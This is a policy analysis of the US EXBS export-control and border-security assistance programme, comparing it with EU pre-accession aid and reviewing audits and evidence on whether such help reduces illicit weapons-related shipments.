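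A recipient can also do some of the coordinating. According to a chapter on Croatia in Michel and Lehofer's collection, Croatian officials planned seminars with both the EU programme and EXBS to avoid duplication. The EU programme helped them align the law with the acquis and introduced them to their future colleagues, while EXBS helped them build a tool for companies' compliance programmes. Croatia began receiving EU help with export controls in 2005, the year it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use items. It joined the EU in 2013.

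The same chapter mostly credits a few officials who stayed in their jobs throughout, and warns that the work would slow if they left. After accession the EU started inviting them to other countries as "EU experts", although many had already been giving much the same talks while their country was still a candidate. Croatia itself was still receiving American help in 2017, four years after it joined.

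## How does the US export-control program work?

The US State Department runs EXBS to keep weapons, and the goods and knowledge needed to make them, away from governments and groups that the United States considers dangerous. The program pays for legal advice and training much like the EU's, and also for X-ray vans, rebuilt border posts and courses for detectives. Croatia could keep receiving American help after it joined the EU because EXBS is not meant to prepare countries to join any organization.

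### From the former Soviet Union to the rest of the world

EXBS grew out of American "threat reduction" aid in the 1990s. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left nuclear material, weapons factories and unpaid specialists in new states with poorly guarded borders and few export-control laws. The United States paid mainly to dismantle weapons and secure dangerous material. This could not stop a factory manager from selling sensitive machinery abroad, so American officials also began helping these governments write export laws and train customs officers.

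A State Department brochure from December 2008 describes the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as the original focus of EXBS. By then the program had worked with more than sixty countries and had stopped working with some of them.

The EXBS program has always served American security first. Ford (2018), who oversaw it as assistant secretary of state, argued in the speech *Reforming Nonproliferation Programming* that the United States should work with foreign partners to make itself clearly safer, not for the sake of the partnership.

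This purpose gives the State Department more freedom than the EU has. Any candidate may one day join the EU, so the Commission has to care about a candidate with weak controls even if nobody is smuggling through it. The State Department can leave such a country alone and spend the money elsewhere. But it has less to offer a reluctant government, because it cannot grant or refuse EU membership. The United States has other means of pressure, such as sanctions, but they are not part of EXBS.

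### How a country moves through the program

EXBS works in a cycle. Officials choose a country, assess its export controls, decide which gaps matter most, and plan and pay for activities to close them. Then they assess the controls again and either start another round or end the aid.

For years, the Office of Export Control Cooperation was responsible for most of this work. According to the State Department, its duties included assessing partner countries' export controls and running EXBS to improve them. It also chaired the US interagency working group on export-control aid and advised on other agencies' proposed projects abroad. Its assessments did not determine whether a country could join any organization.

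Ford's rules required officials to link every proposed project to a national-security priority, and projects competed for money. His priorities included the nuclear and missile programmes of North Korea and Iran, chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia's "malign and destabilizing activities". Because a weak licensing office was not enough to justify funding, officials who wanted to train its staff might have to show, for example, that Iranian buyers were using the country's trading companies.

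The assessment covers the same five areas as the training, from law to coordination between agencies. In the candidate state whose manufacturer wanted to export a milling machine, for example, assessors might find that the law does not cover drawings sent by email and that the licensing office has two clerks and no engineer. They might also find that customs officers cannot see which licences the office has refused, and that no prosecutor has ever brought an export-control case.

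The assessors then have to decide which gaps to address first. Training prosecutors first would achieve little, because they cannot charge anyone for emailing a drawing until parliament makes it an offence. Connecting customs to the licensing office would help sooner, but only if the office had begun to refuse the right applications. A plan might therefore begin with a lawyer and an engineer, and leave the expensive software until the second year. Donors may find this order hard to keep to, because a new scanner offers a minister publicity that an amended regulation does not.

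Reassessment is harder because smuggled shipments of weapons technology are too rare for officials to plot a trend, as they might with drugs. Ford gave the example of a border crossing that smugglers used to pass through easily, where guards now find nothing suspicious. The new scanners and training may have frightened the smugglers away, or there may never have been much smuggling of weapons technology there, in which case the United States wasted its money.

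Ford thought officials could still compare a partner's skills and procedures before and after the aid, but he conceded that the program could not comprehensively evaluate its work on choosing cargo to inspect, searching it and investigating smugglers with its existing method. EXBS was reviewing that method at the time.

The cycle is supposed to end with graduation, when the State Department judges that a country meets international standards and stops giving it regular aid. Unlike joining the EU, graduation requires no vote by other governments and brings no new market, funds or say in joint decisions. The country mainly loses free training and equipment. A government that values these may not be in a hurry to graduate, whereas a candidate for the EU is usually in a hurry to join.

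In a related program against nuclear smuggling, the State Department has tried to make graduation more attractive. By 2018 it had named two countries "advanced partners" because they could prevent, detect and respond to such smuggling themselves. They could then help train their neighbours, much as the EU asks its more experienced partners to do. Ford wanted the department to plan for graduation in more of its programs, partly because ending one would free money for a country in greater need.

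Graduation is also based on a country's system at one point in time. Suppliers keep adding new technologies to their control lists, and a licensing office that was good enough when the trainers left may fall behind if its only engineer resigns. The State Department can give a former partner occasional technical help, but it has no membership rules to make the country maintain its standards.

### What partners receive

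By 2008 EXBS offered nearly a hundred kinds of activity and training. Some of these, such as legal advice and courses on recognising controlled goods, were similar to what EU seminars offered.

The program goes further than the EU's in paying for equipment and software. It supplies licensing software, which also helps ministries consult each other about an application. It has given customs officers and border guards vans fitted with X-ray machines, and it can upgrade a whole border crossing.

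The State Department works with the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, according to the brochure. Commerce licenses most American exports of dual-use items, and Homeland Security includes the customs service. Energy oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it employs people who can recognize centrifuge parts. Justice can send prosecutors. A foreign official may therefore learn from someone with the same job, as in a twinning project. EXBS has also posted advisers to some American embassies, where they can follow up with local agencies between courses.

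The State Department gives other work to outside organisations. *State Department's EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support (2026)*, a call for proposals, offered a single award of $2.4 million for legal help in Asia and Europe. Think tanks, universities and companies could apply, but none could make a profit from the award. The work covers weak or incomplete export controls in the Philippines, Cambodia and Malaysia. It also covers how these countries screen foreign investment, since a hostile buyer can acquire a technology by buying the company that owns it. In Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips, the concern is skilled smuggling networks that exploit gaps in the control of supply chains, finance and shipping.

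In Jordan, EXBS combined different kinds of help. It first taught customs officers to identify controlled goods. Building on that training, it worked with the Container Control Programme of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to set up a specialised enforcement unit at the port of Aqaba. EXBS and the World Customs Organization also installed a system at the port for picking out suspicious cargo. Ford said this work had improved Jordan's capabilities but gave no figures for what the unit had caught.

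Much of the program deals with border security and counterterrorism rather than licensing machine tools. At Rabia, on Iraq's border with Syria, EXBS repaired the crossing, trained its guards and supplied X-ray equipment for luggage and cargo, mainly to keep out Islamic State weapons and fighters. In Egypt, American investigators trained the agency responsible for fighting corruption and cross-border crime, to help prevent terrorist attacks on public transport. EXBS has trained Libyan border officials since April 2017 despite the civil war. It could not work safely inside Yemen, so Saudi Arabia hosted the Yemeni trainees and contributed about $300,000 in kind.

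These projects may have been good uses of the money, but they make the program's budget a poor guide to how much export-control help it gives. Officers can use an X-ray machine to find a rifle hidden in a crate of tractor parts, but not to determine whether a milling machine needs an export licence.

A newer project addresses that officer's problem more directly. In July 2026 the State Department's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026) invited proposals for a smartphone app to help frontline officers identify controlled goods. The project would also teach export-control authorities to look for suspicious patterns in trade data. The app could be very useful at a small border post with no engineer, but the officer would still need the authority to hold the crate and someone to call about the licence.

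### Ranking countries by threat

When Ford took over, most of the EXBS budget was in 55 accounts for individual countries and five for regions. Officials generally had to spend the money in the country or region named on the account. If a smuggling route moved to another country, they could not easily send trainers there.

Ford thought this arrangement suited officials who wanted as many partnerships as possible. He began a multiyear transition to larger global and regional accounts. EXBS aimed to roughly double its central account and triple the regional ones.

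To decide where the money should go, the Office of Export Control Cooperation developed the Threat Prioritization Index, which ranked all 67 partners. The index used public sources and intelligence to assess each country's weapons proliferation risk, its ability to reduce that risk, and the sensitive trade starting in or passing through it. Sandia National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was helping to extend the index to the whole world so that it could also identify countries that EXBS had never helped.

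Ford did not explain how much weight the index gave to each factor, and the weights could change the ranking a great deal. For example, a poor, landlocked country with almost no export controls and no industry that makes sensitive goods has a weaker system than a rich port state with a competent licensing office. But if the port state handles millions of containers a year, some of them bound for Iran, it may well offer a better chance of stopping a dangerous shipment, and an index based on threats could reasonably rank it first.

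A body that admits members would have more trouble using such a ranking. If every member will receive the same sensitive technology, the landlocked country's weak controls start to matter the day it joins, even if little passed through it before. EXBS can spend its next dollar where it will reduce the threat most, but a membership body also has to check whether each candidate meets the minimum standard.

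Ford said that the index had so far placed South and Eastern Europe among the lower threats. As a result, EXBS planned to finish its existing work there quickly and hand over its local assets and facilities to the host countries by 30 September 2019, the end of the fiscal year. It would still offer limited technical help so that the results lasted. The move would free nearly $10 million for global and regional accounts, about a sixth of the program's 2016 budget.

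The new plan differed from graduation, which depends on how good a country's controls are, though a partner might have found it hard to tell the two apart. Under the plan, a country could lose most of its aid because other countries had become more dangerous, even if its own licensing office was still understaffed. Ford spoke of ending support as the "program mission is accomplished", but a low threat ranking does not by itself show that a country meets international standards.

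It is unclear whether the State Department carried out the plan. Ford did not name the countries involved, and the department does not appear to have published a list of the programmes it closed. A later award for the Balkans would not show that the plan was dropped, because the plan allowed some technical help to continue. EXBS still had some involvement in Europe in June 2026, when its call for legal support covered the continent.

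The plan is especially ill-suited to Ukraine. In the same speech, Ford praised Norway for helping to buy equipment for EXBS work on Ukraine's borders, and he listed countering Russia among the top priorities. Less than four years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion, which made stolen weapons and sanctions evasion much more urgent concerns across the region. An index can change as quickly as its data, but a local office that has closed and handed over its equipment takes longer to rebuild, and the officials who knew the host country's customs service may have moved on.

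### The freeze and the merger

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of foreign aid and a 90-day pause in development assistance. The State Department also paused most humanitarian and security aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio then allowed some programs to resume. The pause probably affected EXBS, but the State Department does not appear to have published how much of the program's work stopped, or for how long.

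The best evidence comes from organisations that do similar work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Foreign Aid Freeze Halts DOJ Overseas Enforcement* describes how the freeze stopped Justice Department work with foreign law enforcement, most of which the State Department funds. Past and present staff warned that even a short pause would do lasting harm, partly because local support workers would be hard to rehire. The Better World Campaign, which promotes American support for the UN, reported that a stop-work order had ended Container Control Programme training at the Mexican port of Manzanillo. EXBS had worked with the same UN programme at Aqaba.

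These accounts show how a freeze could have interrupted EXBS, but they do not prove that it did in any particular country. They also show the risk to candidates of depending on a single donor. When the EU withholds a payment from Ukraine, the Ukrainian government knows which reform it has missed and can still complete it. An EXBS partner in January 2025 could have kept every promise and still lost its trainers, because the freeze did not depend on its performance.

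In July 2025 the State Department merged its nonproliferation bureau, which ran EXBS, with its arms-control bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees the new bureau, described the merger to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* and said that the two old bureaus had often been at odds. The department had already reorganised its offices in this field four times, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*.

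EXBS now belongs to the merged bureau. A call for proposals from June 2026 refers to the responsible office as "ACN/EXBS", using the new bureau's initials. *Export Control and Related Border Security*, the White House budget office's public description of the program, still names the old bureau and the Office of Export Control Cooperation.

The same reorganisation also put the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement under DiNanno. All three bureaus help foreign governments with border security, so a customs service could easily be dealing with more than one of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which a Republican congressman introduced in May, encourages the State Department to plan and evaluate such aid jointly. It would also authorise an Office of Export Controls and Border Security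 within the merged bureau and require a strategy for its work. The House sent the bill to its foreign affairs committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Money and priorities in 2026

Congress does not set a separate public budget for EXBS, which shares an account with mine clearance, counterterrorism and the American contribution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2026 budget agreement, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives this account $870 million and has no line for EXBS. Congress passed the budget on 3 February 2026, according to an updated report by the Congressional Research Service (2025).

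A more specific figure comes from the White House budget office, which releases money to departments in stages. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a public copy of the office's decisions, lists $55.0 million for EXBS from funds available in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. An earlier decision had raised the amount from $18.6 million to $41.0 million. The final sum is close to the $58.7 million that EXBS had in 2016, though it is worth less after inflation. It comes from a single two-year fund, and EXBS may also receive money from other funds, so it is not quite a yearly budget.

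The program will be even harder to follow if Congress accepts the budget request for 2027. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) asks for $745 million for the shared account and combines all arms-control and nonproliferation work in a single $290 million line. Neither this request nor the 2026 calls for proposals give the number of EXBS partners. Ford's count of 67 is eight years old and may be out of date.

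In its funding request, the State Department proposes to shift resources towards stopping China from stealing advanced American technology, including AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. It plans to help other countries strengthen their export controls, cybersecurity and screening of foreign investment, and to continue working against the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. The House bill also defines the new office's purpose partly as protecting critical technologies that originate in the United States.

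Recent funding offers follow these priorities. In June 2026 the State Department's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* (2026) invited bids for a $5.4 million project in countries that mine or transport critical minerals. Many dual-use items contain these minerals, so the project has some connection to weapons. But it also aims to secure supplies for American industry, which a partner government may not consider its most urgent problem. Applicants had 25 days, about half the time EU member states normally get for a twinning proposal.

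Another funding call from the merged bureau offers $4.0 million for work that includes helping Gulf governments meet the conditions of US export licences for AI technology. The call is reproduced in the grants database Grantable, and its number falls between those of two EXBS calls, so the same office probably prepared it. Gulf governments want the technology, and the United States can refuse to license its export if they do not protect it. This gives them a reason to accept advice on export controls. Most EXBS partners have no such reason, but candidate states have a similar one for listening to Brussels.

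## Does the help work?

There is good evidence that the help produces laws, trained officers and equipment, and some evidence that it leads to better export controls. There is very little evidence that it achieves the donors' purpose, which is to stop dangerous shipments.

The main difficulty in judging this help is that success is very hard to observe. At Ford's quiet border crossing, the guards may have deterred smugglers, or there may never have been any. If seizures rise after a training course, customs officers may have become better at catching smugglers, or more smugglers may be using the crossing.

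Records of known violations are only weak evidence of whether the help works. *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks, 2024) compiles more than 800 violations from 2007 to 2022, using documents published by the US government. Countries define illegal exports differently and vary in how well they detect and prosecute them, so nobody knows what share of the total these cases represent. Few other governments publish such cases, so the data cover only American cases. If a smuggler bought a machine in a candidate state and shipped it straight to Iran, the case would probably not appear.

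### Courses, offices and shipments

Suppose a donor has helped the candidate state whose manufacturer wanted to export a milling machine. The donor can easily count its activities, such as the courses it ran and the scanners it delivered. With more effort, an evaluator can visit the licensing office and check whether the system has improved, for example whether an engineer now reads the technical descriptions. But to find out whether the help prevented a diversion, in which a controlled item reaches a forbidden user, the evaluator would have to know what would have happened to the machine without the help.

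Officers can attend an excellent course and return to an office that ignores what they learned. Even if the office improves, a smuggler buying for a missile programme may turn to a manufacturer in a neighbouring country. The programme would then still get its machine, even though the donor would see fewer suspicious orders in the country it helped.

### The 2004 rating

In 2004 the White House budget office rated EXBS "Effective", the highest grade it gave to government programs. The assessment, *Export Control Assistance*, gives EXBS 100 percent each for purpose, planning and management, and 80 percent for results.

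Only five of the 25 questions were about results. One was about how EXBS compared with similar programs, and the assessment marked it as not applicable because no comparable program existed. Another was about efficiency, and the answer was that new contracts had sped up deliveries. The other three were about whether EXBS was meeting its long-term and annual goals and whether independent evaluations showed that it worked. The evidence came largely from the State Department's own performance plan and from assessments by the University of Georgia.

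The department's two main targets were to more than double, between fiscal years 2004 and 2006, the number of countries whose export controls met international standards, and to cut the average delivery time for training and equipment by two months a year. Faster delivery is useful, but equipment that arrives sooner may still go unused. EXBS later stopped tracking delivery times.

The other target was better because it concerned the partner's system. The White House found "substantial progress" towards it in the Balkans and in Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Thailand, Cyprus and Malta. By the end of fiscal year 2007, only Cyprus and Malta, which had both joined the EU in 2004, had graduated.

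### The Georgia assessments

The State Department relied on the Center for International Trade and Security at the University of Georgia to find out whether partners were improving. The center assessed each partner's export controls in fiscal year 2003 and was supposed to repeat the assessment every other year. It already had experience with such work. Beck (2000) was leading a project there to evaluate export controls country by country when he asked how well they were working in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*.

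Walsh (2004), in a master's thesis at the same university, describes the method. Assessors fill in a questionnaire about ten elements of an export-control system:

- the legal framework and licensing system
- control lists
- the administrative process
- the authority of customs
- adherence to the international export-control regimes
- a "catch-all" clause, which lets officials stop an unlisted item if they suspect that it is meant for a weapon
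- gathering and sharing information
- verification
- training
- penalties

The questions for each element cover policies, institutions and behaviour. In the milling-machine case, an assessor would ask whether the law requires a licence, whether there is an office to issue it, and whether that office refuses suspicious buyers. This design is sensible because a country cannot do well on all three just by passing a model law.

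Behaviour is by far the hardest to assess. Walsh used the method to compare the EU's dual-use regulations of 1994 and 2000, and found that answering the questions about behaviour would require fifteen evaluations, one for each member state at the time. That was too much for a thesis, so Walsh assessed only policies and institutions. An assessor with a few days in a foreign capital is also tempted to skip behaviour, since a ministry can hand over its regulations in an afternoon but may not want to show its licensing files.

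Another complication is that training is one of the ten elements, so a country may score higher after an EXBS course even if its officers never use what they learned. The score would then partly measure the aid itself.

According to the White House, the Georgia assessment showed that many countries had "progressed considerably" through EXBS. The White House gives no scores for individual countries, so an outsider cannot tell whether "considerably" means that a state had begun to refuse licences or had adopted a control list. Comparing a country's scores before and after the aid would not show what caused the change either, because many of these governments also received European help over the same years, and Resolution 1540 bound them all from 2004.

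The center was outside the government, but its client was probably the office whose program it was assessing. The assessment calls the center a "neutral third party", but it also says that EXBS would "accept" three full and 21 partial assessments in 2007 and 2008, which suggests that the State Department was commissioning the work.

### Twelve graduates

The strongest evidence for EXBS seems to be that twelve countries graduated from the program within four fiscal years. They are the same twelve countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007.

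| Graduated from EXBS (US fiscal year) | Countries | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | May 2004 |
| 2005 | Bulgaria, Romania | January 2007 |
| 2006 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia | May 2004 |
| 2007 | Cyprus, Malta, Slovakia | May 2004 |

By the end of 2008, EXBS had also worked with roughly fifty countries that were not about to join the EU, and none of them graduated. American aid alone therefore cannot explain why the twelve countries graduated.

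The aid may still have contributed. Measuring its effect would require some countries that joined the EU without it, but all twelve in this group had American help, EU money and a strong reason to finish the job. Comparing them with each other therefore can't separate the effects of the three. The twelve also differed from many other partners in ways unrelated to either donor. Most were richer than Moldova or Kyrgyzstan, for example, and could more easily afford a working licensing office.

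Joining the EU also improves a country's export controls on paper, even without any training, because the EU's dual-use regulation includes a control list and a catch-all clause. An assessor using the Georgia method would probably then raise the country's marks for several elements at once.

The State Department evidently considered something besides EU membership when deciding when a country should graduate from its help. Bulgaria and Romania graduated more than a year before they joined the EU, while Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia graduated more than two years after joining. Croatia later continued to receive American help as an EU member. However, the other factor may have been how quickly each project could finish.

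The department also had a reason to judge that countries had graduated, because it reported the number of graduates as its main measure of success. Its target for fiscal year 2006 was three, and four countries graduated.

Cyprus and Malta show that graduation is weak evidence about actual shipments. Both are small states with busy ports, where the main danger is that controlled goods will pass through on their way elsewhere. Walsh notes that the EU's dual-use regulation of 2000 left control of this transit trade to national governments. EU law therefore helped the two countries least with their main risk.

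GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, selected both among 13 places for its study of illegal transshipment, *Export Controls* (2012). It considered how busy the ports were and whether local companies were on American warning lists. GAO also reports that the US Treasury had sanctioned a Maltese subsidiary of an Iranian shipping line, which it accused of helping Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. This does not prove that Malta's controls had failed, since a country's location can attract smugglers even if its officials are competent.

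### Detectors in the basement

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002) examined US help against nuclear smuggling, including what became of American equipment. Six US agencies had spent about $86 million on this help in some 30 countries between 1992 and 2001, and EXBS was one of several programs involved. GAO's auditors visited four countries and heard from officials of 17 that had received help.

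Some of the help clearly worked. All 17 countries said they had received equipment and training they needed, and some would otherwise have had no radiation detectors at their borders. In July 2001, detectors supplied by the Defense Department found radioactive material in a truck two days after they went into service. In 1999, customs officers in a country that had received American training seized weapons-usable nuclear material from the boot of a car. This seizure is about the closest the American audits come to documenting a case of prevention, although the evidence that the training made the difference came from the US Customs Service, which had provided the training.

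Other detections are harder to judge. American-funded equipment in Russia had detected radioactive material more than 275 times, but these cases included contaminated scrap metal. The figure shows that the machines were switched on and working, but not how many smugglers they stopped.

The same auditors found a great deal of equipment that was doing nothing:

- In one former Soviet country, about half of the detectors for pedestrians were not working or had never been installed. Officials there said they had received more than they could use.
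- Detectors for Lithuania spent about two years in the basement of the US embassy because the two governments disagreed over a power supply costing $12,600.
- Protective suits and other equipment worth about $80,000 waited in an embassy garage for seven months because the United States and Estonia had not finished an agreement on handing them over.
- The State Department gave Bulgaria a detector that ended up on an unused road.
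- One country received X-ray vans worth about $900,000 that could not cope with its winters. It moved them somewhere warmer and could still use them for only nine months a year.

American officials called the practice behind many of these failures "drop and run". Agencies delivered the equipment and left, often without enough money for maintenance or training. Partners were supposed to report faults, but many did not. A Defense Department official described expensive machines that local officers used only when American delegations visited, and others that went unused because nobody had bought new batteries.

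Part of the problem was that funding had grown faster than anyone could spend it. The yearly allocation for EXBS rose from $3 million in 1998 to $40.1 million in 2001. The US Customs Service, which did much of the work, carried $33.1 million of unspent money into the next year.

Even the working detectors varied in quality. The Energy Department installed monitors in Russia that could detect neutrons, which makes plutonium easier to find. The State Department gave other countries cheaper monitors that could not, because it doubted that those countries could maintain anything more complicated. That concern was reasonable in places without reliable electricity, but the choice left some borders weaker than others. It also makes an absence of alarms even harder to interpret, since the cheaper monitors might miss plutonium.

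Training and equipment cannot do much about corruption. An official from one country told GAO that border guards had switched off their radiation detectors in exchange for a bottle of alcohol. These guards knew how to use the equipment, so more training would not have helped. Russia dismissed about 1,500 customs officers for corruption in 1998.

Many partners did not regularly tell the United States what their detectors had found, and two American advisers said that local officials had ignored their requests for the information. GAO concluded that without such data it was difficult to assess what the equipment had achieved. The partners may have had good reasons not to share it, because reporting stolen uranium is embarrassing and may reveal an investigation. But a donor that wants to measure results probably has to agree on reporting with its partners before it provides the equipment.

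The State Department had begun to deal with the neglect by paying for 22 advisers, mostly retired customs officers, who covered 25 countries. They checked where the equipment was, arranged repairs and made sure the right people attended courses. Officials in the partner countries said the advisers were good at solving problems with equipment. A resident adviser costs far more than a visiting trainer, but will notice within weeks if a monitor has not been unpacked.

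Lithuania, Estonia and Bulgaria all graduated within about four years of these findings. They may have fixed their problems quickly, in which case the advisers deserve credit. Or the assessments may have revealed little about whether equipment worked, because most of the ten elements concern laws and procedures.

### What later reviews looked at

The State Department's own inspectors have mainly examined how it manages the money. The *Report of Inspection, Bureau of Nonproliferation* (2004), from the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes an office of 13 people overseeing $36 million in EXBS funds. Some of the government agencies that carried out its projects had not met its standards, so it had started to make them compete for the work. The office, which advised foreign licensing offices on building expertise, also struggled to keep its own staff because other offices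 lured good people away with promises of promotion.

The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation* lists 31 recommendations from a later inspection. They cover the tracking of funds, staff training, leadership and the air conditioning in the data centres. Good management matters, as the Lithuanian detectors show, but a well-run program can still teach the wrong people, and none of the recommendations is to check whether the bureau's help had improved export controls abroad.

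GAO's 2012 report describes American training in the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and 2010, including a seminar on investigating and stopping illegal transfers. It also covers 1,412 visits that US Commerce Department officials and colleagues made to foreign companies between 2008 and 2010 to check whether American goods were where they should be. More than half of the visits were in the 13 transshipment countries, and in a third of those visits officials found the wrong user or the wrong use. Hong Kong, Singapore and the Emirates accounted for 62 percent of the bad results worldwide.

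These figures do not show whether the training in the Emirates failed. American officials choose which companies to visit, and naturally choose suspicious ones, so the figures do not give the share of all shipments that are diverted. There are also no comparable figures from before the training, and GAO did not try to estimate the effect of EXBS. Still, visits like these measure diversion much more directly than a count of seminars does. If officials picked some companies at random and repeated the visits every few years, they could learn whether a partner was improving.

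The most recent large audit is about Ukraine. Between February and December 2022, the bureau that ran EXBS committed more than $82 million to Ukraine and neighbouring countries through EXBS and two other programs. The money paid for border security, protective suits, night-vision equipment and small drones, among other things. The State Department OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation Administration of Assistance* (2024) examined 15 grants, contracts and agreements worth $64 million and found that the bureau had generally followed the rules.

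Officials could not travel to see the equipment because of the war and a staff shortage at the embassy in Kyiv. Instead, they asked recipients to confirm deliveries, looked at photographs and held video calls. This was probably the best they could do in 2022, but a photograph of a detector in use shows only that somebody used it that day. The auditors recommended finding other ways to arrange visits, such as hiring contractors.

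The other main weakness, which war does not explain, was that progress reports from the organisations that received money did not compare their results with their goals. An official in Washington could therefore read that a course had taken place without learning whether it had met its purpose. The auditors asked the bureau to require that comparison. Even if every report had included it, the audit would not have shown whether the help kept weapons or technology out of the wrong hands, because the auditors were checking compliance with American rules.

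### What the EU's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its money, has paid more attention to results. Its reports on candidate states deal mostly with courts, customs and public administration. Export controls depend on the same things as these areas, including officials who apply the law and can resist political pressure.

In *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022), the Court of Auditors found that EU help had improved technical matters, such as the efficiency of courts and the drafting of laws, but had done little to bring about fundamental reforms. The auditors mainly blamed a lack of political will in the region. The EU had set aside about €700 million to support the rule of law there between 2014 and 2020.

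The Court of Auditors had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier in *EU pre-accession assistance to Turkey* (2018). Projects generally delivered the planned results and helped bring Turkish administration closer to EU standards. But the Commission had spent little on the most sensitive problems, such as the independence of judges and high-level corruption, and Turkey's backsliding put the results at risk. If a programme avoids subjects on which the government will not cooperate, most of its projects can succeed without addressing the main problem.

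Reports from the Phare period, before IPA, focused more on administrative capacity. In a 2006 report on Phare investments in Bulgaria and Romania, the Court of Auditors attributed many of the delays and disappointing results to weak administration, which was also why the candidates needed the money.

The Court of Auditors examined twinning in 2003, five years after it began. The auditors thought it a constructive idea and found that it had helped candidates adopt and apply EU law. However, projects had not achieved their aim of leaving behind fully working, lasting organisations. The auditors considered that aim too ambitious for a single project and criticised the slow, complicated procedures.

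*Europeanization, Conditionality and Domestic Change* (Papadimitriou and Phinnemore, 2004) found that twinning in Romania had an uneven effect on administrative reform, which depended heavily on conditions inside the country. An adviser from a member state could bring experience and draft procedures, but needed local officials with the authority and willingness to use them. The finding comes from one country, and a difficult one, so it may understate what twinning can do in a better-run administration, but it fits what the EU's auditors found elsewhere.

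Romania graduated from EXBS in fiscal year 2005, a year after this study appeared. The study's judgment and the decision to graduate Romania could both be right, because a country can have a good export-control office inside a weak civil service. The office's performance then depends heavily on whether the few people who run it stay.

### After accession

Some reforms a state makes as a candidate may fade after it joins. The best evidence concerns the civil service as a whole, which is relevant to export controls because civil-service rules can protect trained licensing officers from losing their jobs after an election.

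Meyer-Sahling (2009) compared eight countries that joined the EU in 2004 in *Sustainability of Civil Service Reforms in Central and Eastern Europe Five Years After EU Accession*. The three Baltic states had broadly continued their reforms, while Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had reversed or abandoned much of what they had started. Poland and Slovakia had abolished the central offices that managed their civil services. All eight countries had graduated from EXBS.

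Export controls in Poland and Slovakia did not necessarily get worse after accession, because the EU's dual-use regulation remained binding and a member state that ignores EU law can end up in court. Civil-service reform had much weaker protection, because the EU had little binding law on how a member state should run its ministries. A reform is therefore more likely to survive accession if a law that others can enforce requires it. Even where such a law keeps a licensing office open, a minister can still let its experienced engineers go.

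There is little evidence about what happens to officers after their training. GAO counted more than 3,500 border and law-enforcement officers whom American agencies had trained by 2001, but not how many were still in their posts. Croatia's reliance on a few long-serving officials suggests that retention matters. Donors could measure it at little cost by phoning a sample of trainees after three years and asking where they work.

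### Why some states build export controls

In *Complying by Denying*, Stinnett, Early and colleagues (2011) compared many countries to test statistically why states develop export controls. They concluded that a state's capacity is an important factor. This supports the view of Chayes and Chayes that many governments fall short because they cannot do better.

The finding is encouraging for donors but does not show that their help works. A country with a rich economy and a competent civil service may have good export controls because it built up both over decades, and a two-year training programme may not be able to supply the same kind of capacity. Comparisons of aid are also difficult because donors do not choose partners at random. If they favour countries with serious problems, aid will look useless or even harmful because those countries tend to have weaker controls. Aid will look better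 than it is if donors favour cooperative governments.

In a dissertation, Starks studied illegal shipments rather than laws, treating countries as points in a network and estimating what makes an illegal shipment between two of them more or less likely. For dual-use goods, geographical proximity and economic globalisation both made a difference. Starks found mixed evidence that states in more of the international export-control regimes were more likely to receive illegal shipments.

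The result suggests that whether a country has the right laws and memberships is a poor guide to where illegal goods go, even though members of these regimes are meant to have some of the best controls in the world. Joining a regime probably does not itself attract smugglers. Members tend to have advanced industries that want controlled goods, and their authorities may cooperate more with American investigators, which would bring more cases to light.

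### Where the evidence agrees

American and European auditors, working separately on different programmes, found much the same pattern. Help works well for things a donor can write, teach or deliver. It is less reliable when the partner has to pay for upkeep, keep its staff or confront powerful people. A resident adviser could correct the poor planning that left the Bulgarian detector on the unused road. But better equipment or another adviser would not by themselves have made the Western Balkan governments willing to reform their courts.

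Help also seems to achieve more when the government has its own reason to finish the work. The records of the twelve graduates and the studies of Romania and the Western Balkans suggest this. However, the Western Balkan governments also hoped to join the EU, and that was not enough. For most of them membership was distant and uncertain, while the twelve had a date or could expect one soon. A promise of membership is probably a much weaker incentive if ministers expect to leave office before their country joins.

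Neither the American nor the European auditors measured how many diversions the help prevented, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They could get closer to an answer by testing what officers do. At Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, GAO's auditors carried a briefcase containing a radioactive source past a detector, and the alarm went off. Russian officials had planted the source, so this tested only the machine. To test the officers as well, a donor could agree with a partner's government that outsiders would occasionally carry a radioactive source through the airport unannounced, or apply for a licence to sell a milling machine to a trading company with no factory and no website.

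## Does helping a candidate bias the judgment of it?

An institution that trains a candidate's officials and then judges whether the candidate is ready has several reasons to be lenient, but it also learns things about those officials that a visiting inspector would miss. The European Commission and the US State Department both help and judge, so their records offer some evidence on which effect is stronger. Critics have long suspected the Commission of bias, and the two studies that tested for it reached different results. But there seems to be no documented case of either institution passing a country because it had helped it.

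### Why a helper might be too kind

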